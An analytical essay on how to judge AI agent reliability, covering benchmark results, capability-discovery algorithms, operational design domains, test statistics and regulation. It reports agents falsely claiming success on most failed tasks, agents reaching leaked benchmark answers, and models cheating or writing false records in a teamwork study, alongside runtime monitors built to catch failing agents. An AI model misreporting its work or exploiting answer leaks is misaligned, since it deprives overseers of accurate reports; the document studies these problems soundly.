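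The table compares several older and newer models. It uses the site's *Provider* page for Google's models, its *Benchmark* page for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages for the other two rows.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | Ratio after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
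| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
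| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Consistency remains weak across the 15 models, although the newer Gemini models did improve. It also varies with the type of task. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is 0.83 on the airline tasks, which fits getting the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, but only 0.60 on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task.

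Agents also tend to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. On GAIA, consistency scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Some gap is inevitable, because two attempts with the same order must have the same mix, but the same mix can occur in different orders. Resource use also varied considerably on GAIA, especially on hard questions, where the Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions.

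Most agents coped well with faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal success rate, though they encountered few faults. Rewording the tasks did more damage, with agents keeping between 66% and 100% of their normal success rate. The effect was smaller for most leading models on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to a different web search, and the error can grow from there.

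Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination did not improve steadily. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate more closely but is less useful for deciding which answers to check. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

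The Brier-based metric can hide this weakness. An agent that succeeds 79.5% of the time and always reports 79.5% confidence would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.837. GPT-5.5, with the same success rate on the airline tasks, scored 0.844. A constant forecast that matches the success rate would score 0.75 at a success rate of 50% and 0.91 at 90%. The researchers designed their metrics to be independent of success rates, but above 50% this one rises with the success rate even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its own failures.

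Newer models broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline tasks, ten times the rate of GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The researchers describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity of 0.6 is above the weight for "medium", so at least some of its violations were serious.

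### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and one harness

The original airline set has 50 tasks, and the earlier audit found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting from 51.6% (Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) to 67.7% (*GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75. Both pages date from before the consistency correction.

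Removing broken tasks improves measured calibration because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Across the models, predictability and safety improved in almost every case on the clean tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Removing a broken task need not improve consistency, because an agent that fails the task every time already counts as consistent.

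While preparing the final version of the study, the researchers found three leaks in their GAIA harness. Agents could open a folder with the reference answers, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. They closed these leaks and fixed a bug that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

The study used only one harness per benchmark, and another might give a different profile. Gemini 4 Carbon's total failures in some ShellBench harnesses suggest this. Other limits are the narrow range of tasks and the use of a language model to judge safety. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at settings that maximise success. With only 26 airline tasks, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

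### How much reliability a job needs

Variation between attempts is sometimes desirable. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would get a perfect consistency score but be of little use. An agent that tries different routes may be better at overcoming an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the properties to suit the job, or leave some out. This answers the objection for the separate metrics but makes the overall reliability score harder to defend, because consistency makes up a third of it.

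They also distinguish between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable if it runs unattended. In *New Paper*, their essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% would make the other properties unimportant for high-stakes unattended work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such rates. (Whether reliability will improve as capability grows is a separate dispute.) Confirming even 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, ten times as many as for 99%.

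The researchers also acknowledge in the essay that reliability need not be improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. At the time of the preprint, a linear projection from the results put perfect reliability about three years away. The researchers reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

### Newer models as teammates

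The project's site still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, so its results do not cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tests several of these models on a related ability, working with a colleague who causes trouble. The study gave 19 models 240 team tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone with all the facts, so that a failure would reflect poor teamwork and not a lack of skill.

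Each task ran once with a cooperative teammate and three times with a difficult one who, for example, pushed for an unsafe shortcut or withheld a key fact. Every model scored lower with the difficult teammate, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points in their overall teamwork scores.

The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. However, models that did well on these tests with one difficult teammate could still fail in larger teams. The flagship models differed much more when they had to take over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of those tests, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. A company that wants an agent to check other agents' work would learn more from those figures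 than from scores on solo tasks.

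## The view that the system should be queried to learn what it can do

A customer who is unsure about a delivery person can ask whether they would carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and has reason to worry if they say yes in summer. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) uses this example to explain what the user of a grocery robot is missing. A pass rate or reliability score would measure how many deliveries go well, but the user still wouldn't know how the robot would carry ice cream in hot weather.

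Srivastava, Verma and their colleagues at Arizona State University want to give users a readable description of each thing a system can do, including its preconditions and effects. Preconditions are the facts that must hold before an ability works, and effects are the facts that change afterwards. For example, a robot can pick up a cup if the cup is on the table and the gripper is empty, and afterwards the gripper is full. The preconditions give the user part of the system's range of applicability. The effects include any side effects, which the user needs to know to judge the possible harm.

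Most people could not work out such a description by experimenting. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) note in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* that non-experts hesitate to question new AI tools and often don't know what to ask. The researchers therefore wrote a program that chooses the questions. The system under test only has to carry out instructions in a simulator. It does not have to explain itself or, as Verma and Srivastava (2024) point out in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, know the user's vocabulary.

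### How the query algorithm works

The basic algorithm, whose final version appeared in 2021, needs a simulator, a list of the instructions the system accepts, and the user's vocabulary. The vocabulary is a set of statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the gripper is empty". Each comes with a small piece of code that checks it in the simulator.

For every pair of an instruction and a statement, the algorithm has two blanks to fill in. As a precondition, the statement may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. As an effect, the instruction may make the statement true, make it false, or leave it alone. This gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, such as requiring a statement to be true and then making it true. With seven combinations left, a system with a instructions and n statements has

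7^(a × n)

possible descriptions. Two instructions and five statements already allow about 282 million. The algorithm avoids checking them one by one:

1. It picks one blank and writes down the three ways to fill it.
2. It takes two of these candidates and looks for a starting state and a plan for which they predict different results.
3. It has the system carry out the plan in the simulator, and records how many steps the system completed and how things stood at the end.
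4. It discards any candidate that predicted something else, and moves on.

Finding the plan in step 2 is a planning problem whose goal is a point where the two candidates' predictions differ, so ordinary planning software can solve it. The plan may need several steps. For a delivery truck, one useful query is to load the same package twice. A candidate that doesn't record that a loaded package has left the depot predicts that both steps will work, but the real system completes only the first. Discarding a candidate early also removes every fuller description built on it, including three with the next blank filled in, nine with the next two filled in, and so on.

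Suppose a robot has one instruction, "pick up the cup", and the user has three statements: the gripper is empty, the cup is on the table, and the robot is holding the cup. There are 7³ = 343 possible descriptions.

- In the first run, the gripper is empty and the cup is on the table. The robot picks up the cup. This settles all three effects and rules out any description in which the robot could not have started, such as one that requires a full gripper. Eight descriptions remain.
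- In the second run, the gripper holds a spoon and the cup is on the table. The robot fails. Only the gripper is different from the first run, so an empty gripper must be a precondition. Four remain.
- In the third run, the gripper is empty but the cup is in a cupboard. The robot fails again, so the cup has to be on the table. Two remain.

The last two descriptions are identical except that one also requires the robot not to be holding the cup already. No run can distinguish them, because a robot with an empty gripper is never holding the cup. The algorithm therefore returns both, and the user can choose either because they make the same predictions.

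Failures are harder to interpret when they are caused by a fact the algorithm has not yet considered. The algorithm then finds a state in which the instruction works and changes the facts in that state one at a time.

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten standard planning domains, which are small formal worlds that researchers use to compare planning programs. The table shows five of them. The number of possible descriptions is an upper limit calculated from the formula.

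| Domain | Statements | Instructions | Possible descriptions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 5 × 10¹² | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 2 × 10⁹¹ | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 5 × 10⁶²³ | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 10⁸⁴⁵ | 535 |

The average time per query was under 25 milliseconds, except in Freecell, a card game, where it was over two seconds. In two further tests, the simulator returned only pictures, and the researchers wrote an image classifier for each statement. The algorithm again found the correct descriptions, but it needed 252 queries for a game with only 10 statements and two instructions, so the number of queries depends on more than the size of the problem.

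An alternative is to learn from records of what the system happens to do, as the program FAMA does. FAMA sometimes came close to the right description sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it processed more records, so a tester would not know when to stop. Verma and colleagues prove that their own algorithm always stops and that every description it returns is equivalent to the true one. They assume that the system behaves the same way every time and that the user's vocabulary can express the system's true preconditions and effects.

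### Abilities that the user has no name for

The basic algorithm describes individual instructions, which for a video game are keystrokes. Two players with the same keys can differ greatly in what they achieve, because one plans better. Users care about what a system can achieve, and there may be no list of those abilities.

Verma and colleagues' discovery method finds a system's abilities in two phases. In the first phase, the program gives the system random tasks and records every state it passes through. The program then translates the record into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats, since many detailed states look the same in the user's terms. Each remaining change of state is a candidate ability. The program replaces particular objects with variables and merges candidates that have the same form. In the second phase, it completes the candidates' preconditions and effects with queries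 like those above. The program can't give the system a plan made of unnamed abilities, so it provides a series of states and checks whether the system can get from each one to the next by its own methods.

In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the program found an ability that can be used when the player is next to a living monster. Using it leaves the monster dead and its square empty. A person would call this "defeat the monster", a term the program did not have.

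The researchers tested the method on four games, using some agents that searched for solutions and others that followed hand-written rules. The rule-following agents nearly always needed more queries, because they often could not follow a route that did not fit their rules.

To test whether the descriptions help people, the researchers recruited 108 participants online and split them into two equal groups. One group read about the keystrokes in the Zelda-like game, and the other read descriptions of six discovered abilities. For each of five pairs of pictures, participants then chose the sequence that would lead from the first picture to the second. After quality checks, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the ability group. The ability group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

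This test is fairly easy to pass, since a sequence of abilities will usually be shorter than the equivalent sequence of keystrokes. The study did not compare the descriptions with the ordinary manual or table of success rates that a user would otherwise have. It also did not test whether readers could tell which tasks not to give the system.

### Outcomes that vary

Real systems do not give the same result every time. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the method to systems whose actions can have several outcomes. In its example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. It then has a 70% chance of picking up the item, a 20% chance of losing its charge, and a 10% chance of doing nothing.

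Such a description is more useful than a success rate of 70%. If nothing happens, the staff can repeat the instruction, so the robot will eventually succeed in 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78% of cases. If all its failures were harmless, repetition would bring the success rate close to 100%.

The program, called QACE, first learns which outcomes are possible, without estimating their probabilities. Its queries are now policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, because a fixed plan may fail after an unexpected outcome. The system carries out each policy several times (five in the tests), and QACE then estimates the probability of each outcome as the share of runs in which it occurred.

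Verma and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of repetitions grows without limit, provided that the vocabulary can express the system's true behaviour and that there is at least one state from which an observer could tell all the outcomes apart. If the vocabulary had no statement about the battery, for example, losing the charge would look the same as doing nothing. In practice the number of repetitions is limited, so a rare accident may never appear.

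The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, an elevator controller and a first-responder robot. QACE learned from one small problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers checked its predictions on larger problems. In the four cases where they could compare it with GLIB, an earlier program that explores by setting goals, QACE needed at most 4% as many samples to match the best accuracy of one version of GLIB. GLIB did slightly better overall on a warehouse robot with only two abilities.

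### What changed after an update

A description becomes outdated when the system changes. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, start from the old description and recheck only the parts that seem to have changed. In their example, a rover needed a half-full battery to collect a rock sample before an update and a full one afterward. Mission planners who didn't know this would struggle to collect enough samples.

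New abilities are fairly easy to spot, because the rover does something that the old description rules out. A lost ability leaves no such evidence in a record of successful actions, because the rover just recharges before it collects the sample. The researchers therefore put the system in a mode that always finds the shortest plan. If the system takes more steps than the old description requires, it has lost an ability. The program then marks the first action at which the two plans differ and queries only the marked parts.

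The program worked from a single record of ten actions in each of six planning domains. When half of the description had changed, it needed 61 queries in the Rovers domain, while the basic algorithm needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In Blocksworld, the program needed 11 queries and the basic algorithm needed 40.

The drawback of this saving is that the program misses any change that does not show up in the ten actions. Even when more than half of the description had changed, it got at least 70% of the blanks right in five of the six domains. But one wrong precondition could make a mission fail, so a full reassessment is safer after a large update. Nayyar and colleagues do not specify how large the change has to be. Their method for finding lost abilities would also be hard to use on a language-model agent, which has no setting that guarantees the shortest plan, so a detour could be due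 to a lost ability or to chance.

### Tests on language-model agents

*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) describes how to discover a system's abilities when their outcomes are uncertain. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and applies it to agents built on language models and vision-language models.

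Their program gives the agent a goal in the user's vocabulary, such as holding the blue key, and records what happens. It keeps two descriptions of each ability. The pessimistic one covers only the states the program has tried, and the optimistic one extends the observed results to every state where no observation contradicts them. The program searches for a series of goals for which the two descriptions predict different results, and gives these to the agent. Once the two descriptions agree everywhere, any other description that accounts for all the data must agree with them too.

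In one test, GPT-4.1-mini moved a character around a 7 × 7 grid with two locked doors, a key and some lava. When told to reach the north-west quarter, it succeeded 10% of the time, with the side effect of picking up a key and opening a door unnecessarily. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quarter 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B chose the movements of a robot arm at a table with four blocks and a cup. It put the green block on the yellow one about 6% of the time and picked up the whole tower 40% of the time.

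Both models are small and far behind today's, so these success rates don't indicate how well current agents perform. The result with the key is still a good argument for the method, because most people would expect a nearby key to be easier for an agent to fetch than a distant one, and an overall success rate would not have shown that they were wrong.

To check the descriptions, Bramblett and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with the agents' behaviour over 1,000 further episodes. The average error was about 60% lower than with random testing for the GPT-4.1-mini agent, and about 20% lower for the Llama agent, which behaved so erratically that each query was less informative. But before the comparison, they removed the rules for conditions in which the agent never achieved its goal, so the error figures don't show how well the method identifies conditions in which the agent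 is certain to fail. A user would particularly want to know this. The method is also slow. The researchers allowed up to 12 hours for the grid and two days for the table.

### What the guarantees require

These results come from planning domains and small simulated worlds. The guarantees do not extend to open-ended assistants, which meet few of the conditions the proofs assume.

The program needs a simulator that it can reset and, in the newest version, return to any earlier state. This is partly possible for software work, since testers already run agents on virtual computers and in simulated inboxes, but they can't undo the effect of a strange email on a real customer. Verma and colleagues suggest that QACE could query a system directly where safety is not at stake, but they leave the question of when that would be safe to future work.

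All these versions also assume full observability, meaning that nothing relevant is hidden. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption in a related problem, where a program learns the preconditions and effects of actions by interacting with visual environments. But the program learns only what actions do in an environment, and a user would still need to know what a particular agent achieves with them.

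The hardest condition to meet is a fitting vocabulary. Suppose the robot can pick up dry cups but not wet ones, and the user's vocabulary has no statement about wetness. If 80% of the cups in the simulator are dry, the program will report an 80% chance of success. That figure will be wrong in a kitchen where most cups are wet, for the same reason that a benchmark score is wrong for a different mix of tasks. The 80% for fetching the blue key may also be such an average, because the vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent was in. For office work, it is unclear which statements would describe whether a report is sound or an email is tactful.

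AI models could help write the vocabulary. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), researchers used a vision-language model to propose statements about images from demonstrations of a task. Someone would still have to check that the statements cover what matters to the user.

More statements also mean more states to test. Twenty statements allow up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of true and false. Bramblett and colleagues prove that their program finds the true description, assuming it has seen every possible outcome of every ability in every state. The program also expresses each goal in a fixed form, while users word their requests in many ways, and the wording can affect how well an agent does.

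Researchers can question a language model without meeting these conditions if they give up the readable description. *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* presents a method of asking a model follow-up questions and using the probabilities of its responses to predict whether its original answer was correct. This helps a user decide which answers to trust, but only after the user has assigned the task.

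An incomplete description can be useful if the user treats it cautiously. Bramblett and colleagues' program returns the pessimistic version of its description, which covers only states the program has tried, and an operator could approve the system for those states alone.

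## The view that use should be restricted to a validated domain

Approving a robot only for tested conditions follows an old rule of safety engineering. Engineers can't test a machine in every situation it might meet, but they can approve it without discovering everything it can do. They only have to show that it works reliably throughout the approved domain, which takes less evidence when the domain is smaller.

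### Operational design domains in driving

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed and approved a system. The term comes from automated driving. The definition in the engineering standard SAE J3016 includes restrictions on surroundings, region and time of day, and road and traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, an automated motorway driving system might be restricted to divided motorways with clear lane markings, at speeds up to 60 km/h, in daylight, and without snow or heavy rain.

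Testers use the operational design domain to decide which conditions to test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation, so the test cases need to cover the essential ones. Car makers often use classification trees, which divide each condition into a few classes and then combine the classes. Four types of road, three speed bands, four kinds of weather and two light levels already give 96 combinations. The paper argues that real domains are too complex for such trees and need more general descriptions.

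The standard also covers what happens when a car leaves its domain. At level 3, the car signals the driver to take over, and the driver must be ready to. At level 4, the car must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping on the hard shoulder. Only a level 5 car has no restricted domain, so selling an AI assistant for any task is rather like selling a level 5 car.

### The case for giving general-purpose AI a domain

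*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) to general-purpose models. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every kind of use. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general model without a stated domain is intractable because the model has too many applications. Each intended use therefore needs its own risk assessment. Even when two uses share a risk, its causes and consequences may differ.

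Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A self-driving car may correctly move into the lane for its next turn but force another driver to brake hard. Khlaaf therefore adds to the example's functional requirement a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

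Assessors look for such hazards under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, legally protected characteristics, and assets such as data and money. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then add safeguards and rate it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. In one sample entry, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data lacked examples of them.

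These headings are a good checklist, but they don't set a boundary. A clinic that used them would know to consider skin colour, but not which patients the classifier can serve. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to other work.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying benchmarks. They compare "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The creators of GLUE, a test of "general" language understanding, chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly according to licences and file formats. In ImageNet, a "general" collection of pictures, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

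Raji and colleagues say that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a valid measure of general ability. They want benchmarks to test concrete tasks in a stated context, where people can judge what a score means.

Their two main examples are old, and developers of newer benchmarks choose tasks more systematically. Scores on different benchmarks are also strongly correlated, so results on some tasks are evidence about performance on others. Their argument is still a good reason not to treat a high score as permission for any use. But it doesn't show that a narrow test predicts success within its own scope, and that claim needs separate evidence.

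### Domains written for language-model agents

Several recent works specify such limits for agents. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a robot in a care home that takes its instructions through a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. They define the robot's domain by five kinds of condition, and the table shows how each applies to this robot.

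| Condition | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout and obstacles | The furniture is where the robot's map shows it |
| Perceptual | Sensors and visibility | The corridor is bright enough for the cameras |
| Contextual | Time, occupancy and access | No clinical procedure is going on in the room |
| Governance | Authority and policy | The robot's instructions allow it into this area |
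| Social | Roles and privacy | The route avoids filming in a bathroom |

Bensalem and colleagues adjust the robot's level of autonomy, the tools and actions it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint, even inside the domain. In a dim corridor, for example, it may continue at a lower speed. If a room is outside the domain, the system blocks that part of the plan and can also call a person.

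They want three separate checks. The first compares the plan with the user's intent and the rules, the second asks whether the surroundings are in the domain, and the third controls the robot's movements. If each check does its job 99% of the time, all three do so at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%

of the time, even if their failures are related. This is a proposal and not a tested product, and Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the three probabilities for a real agent.

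The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a separate written authorization for each office agent in each workflow. Each authorization records the users, systems and data involved, which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, who supervises the agent, and what evidence the organization needs before giving it more authority. If one agent calls another, the second may do only what both are permitted to do.

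*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) likewise turns a general model into a "Job Performer" by specifying its context, its tools and how people approve its work. None of these proposals shows that an agent is reliable within its limits, which can only be shown by running the agent.

### What a clean test record demonstrates

Suppose testers draw n tasks at random from the domain, run each one from a fresh start, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

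q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The formula also gives the earlier figure of 299 tasks without a failure for a success rate of 99%. A record of 300 runs without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If one of the 300 runs had failed, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

It is hard to show by testing that severe failures are rare enough. Suppose a hospital robot makes 200 medication deliveries a day, or 73,000 a year, and the hospital will accept one dangerous mistake a year on average. The tolerable failure rate is then 1 in 73,000, and testers need about 219,000 deliveries without such a mistake, which is three years of the hospital's normal deliveries. In general, to show that a failure happens at most once in a given period on average, testers need about three times that period of operation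 without the failure.

The bound, like a benchmark score, applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If 3 of the 300 runs involved patients with an allergy, the bound for those patients, calculated from those 3 runs alone, is 63%. Testers who are interested in this group have to sample it separately.

Runs may not be independent. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so 300 steps in one session are not 300 independent trials. Some statistical methods allow for such dependence, but no one has yet extended them to layered agents of this kind. When the model changes, testers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

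Khlaaf's more basic objection to counting failures as if they were random is that software faults are systematic, so they occur whenever the right trigger appears. In one example, a car's speed limit is set to an invalid number, which causes uncontrolled acceleration. The car may complete a thousand journeys without this failure only because the speed limit was never set to an invalid number.

Makers of safety-critical software therefore also rely on strict design methods. Khlaaf accepts that these methods only partly carry over to AI, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. However, engineers can reduce how much they have to show through statistical testing. If an agent can't make payments, for example, they don't need 219,000 test runs to show that it won't pay the wrong person.

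### Keeping an agent inside its domain

The firmest limits are therefore those on what the agent can access. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot access the internet or run arbitrary code. Singapore's IMDA, a government technology regulator, advises organizations to set such limits when they plan an agent.

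Designers can also restrict the agent to a fixed list of operations. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) tested this with nine models in a program for editing 3D scenes. When a request was clear, ordinary code chose the object and the operation, and the model only filled in details. The smallest model's score for picking the right objects rose from 5% to 91%, matching most of the larger models. Its outputs were now always valid operations, which made them easier to check, but it still got 13 of the 88 test cases wrong.

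Another safeguard is to check each request before the agent acts. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-use agent a gate that could inspect files and windows but not change them. The gate refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. But a possible task can still lie outside the approved domain, so a deployed system needs a second check against the domain's conditions. Software that detects unusual inputs can't replace this check because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, it compares an input with the training data and doesn't determine whether the surroundings are within the domain.

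Some problems appear only during the work. Kumar and colleagues found that the agent ended 64 of its 71 failed tasks by reporting success, so a supervisor could not rely on its reports. They built an alarm from outward signs of trouble, such as long outputs, unusual screens, and phrases like "going in circles". At each step t, the program combines these signs into a risk score S_t and updates a running total:

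W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when W_t reaches a set threshold. For example, scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.5 give totals of 0, 1 and 2. One odd step has little effect, but several in a row add up.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, so that at most 10% of them would trigger a false alarm. The alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. Agents that failed quickly and without obvious signs were especially hard to catch. Using the alarm to bring in a stronger model raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361.

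Many organizations would bring in a person instead. The World Economic Forum warns that supervisors get tired, that agents may act faster than people can review, and that reviewers tend to trust automated advice. It recommends rotating reviewers, testing them on cases with known answers, and saving their attention for actions with serious consequences. The system also needs a safe default in case nobody takes over. A level 4 car can stop by itself, but an office agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may leave the accounts in disorder.

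### Intended purpose in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also classifies a system as high-risk or not largely by its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Software that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk, for instance, while software that writes party invitations is not. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and organizations that use these systems have to follow the instructions.

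A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act gives the model's provider separate duties, such as documenting the model and informing companies that build on it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties for that use.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers of these models from August 2026, and set the same start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

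The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it. The risk would depend on how serious a wrong output could be and on whether the software only informs people or acts by itself.

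Model developers could voluntarily file information about a model with the FDA for device makers to use in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. None of this is settled, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

The FDA's clearance of UpDoc shows how narrow an approved use can be. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the FDA cleared the software in December 2025, and that the company calls it the first such medical software to use language models that talk to patients. IntuitionLabs explains that UpDoc is available only by prescription, records information such as blood glucose and meals, and carries out a physician's written insulin instructions rather than letting the language model decide the dose.

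### Straying users, vague limits and lost generality

A stated purpose doesn't stop people from using a system for something else. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a maker's disclaimer is not enough to avoid regulation. It discusses ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI markets as not being a diagnostic tool, although the company acknowledges that users routinely ask its original model about health. Defenders of restricted domains can reply that a good domain restriction includes enforcement, and that the AI Act already covers foreseeable misuse. This reply is convincing for an agent whose harm depends on its tools, but less so for a chatbot, because removing a tool won't stop someone from asking about a rash. Another program then has to classify the question by topic, and it will sometimes be wrong.

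Domains are also hard to describe in ordinary language. No instrument can measure whether a contract is "routine" in the way that a speedometer measures a car's speed. Bensalem and colleagues add that a small change in wording can leave a request's meaning the same or alter it completely, and that there is no adequate measure of the distance between meanings. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the conditions from data instead. Designers can also use conditions that software can check, such as "refunds of up to €100 to a logged-in customer for a ticket in that customer's name". But an agent may meet all of these conditions and still refund a ticket that the airline's policy excludes.

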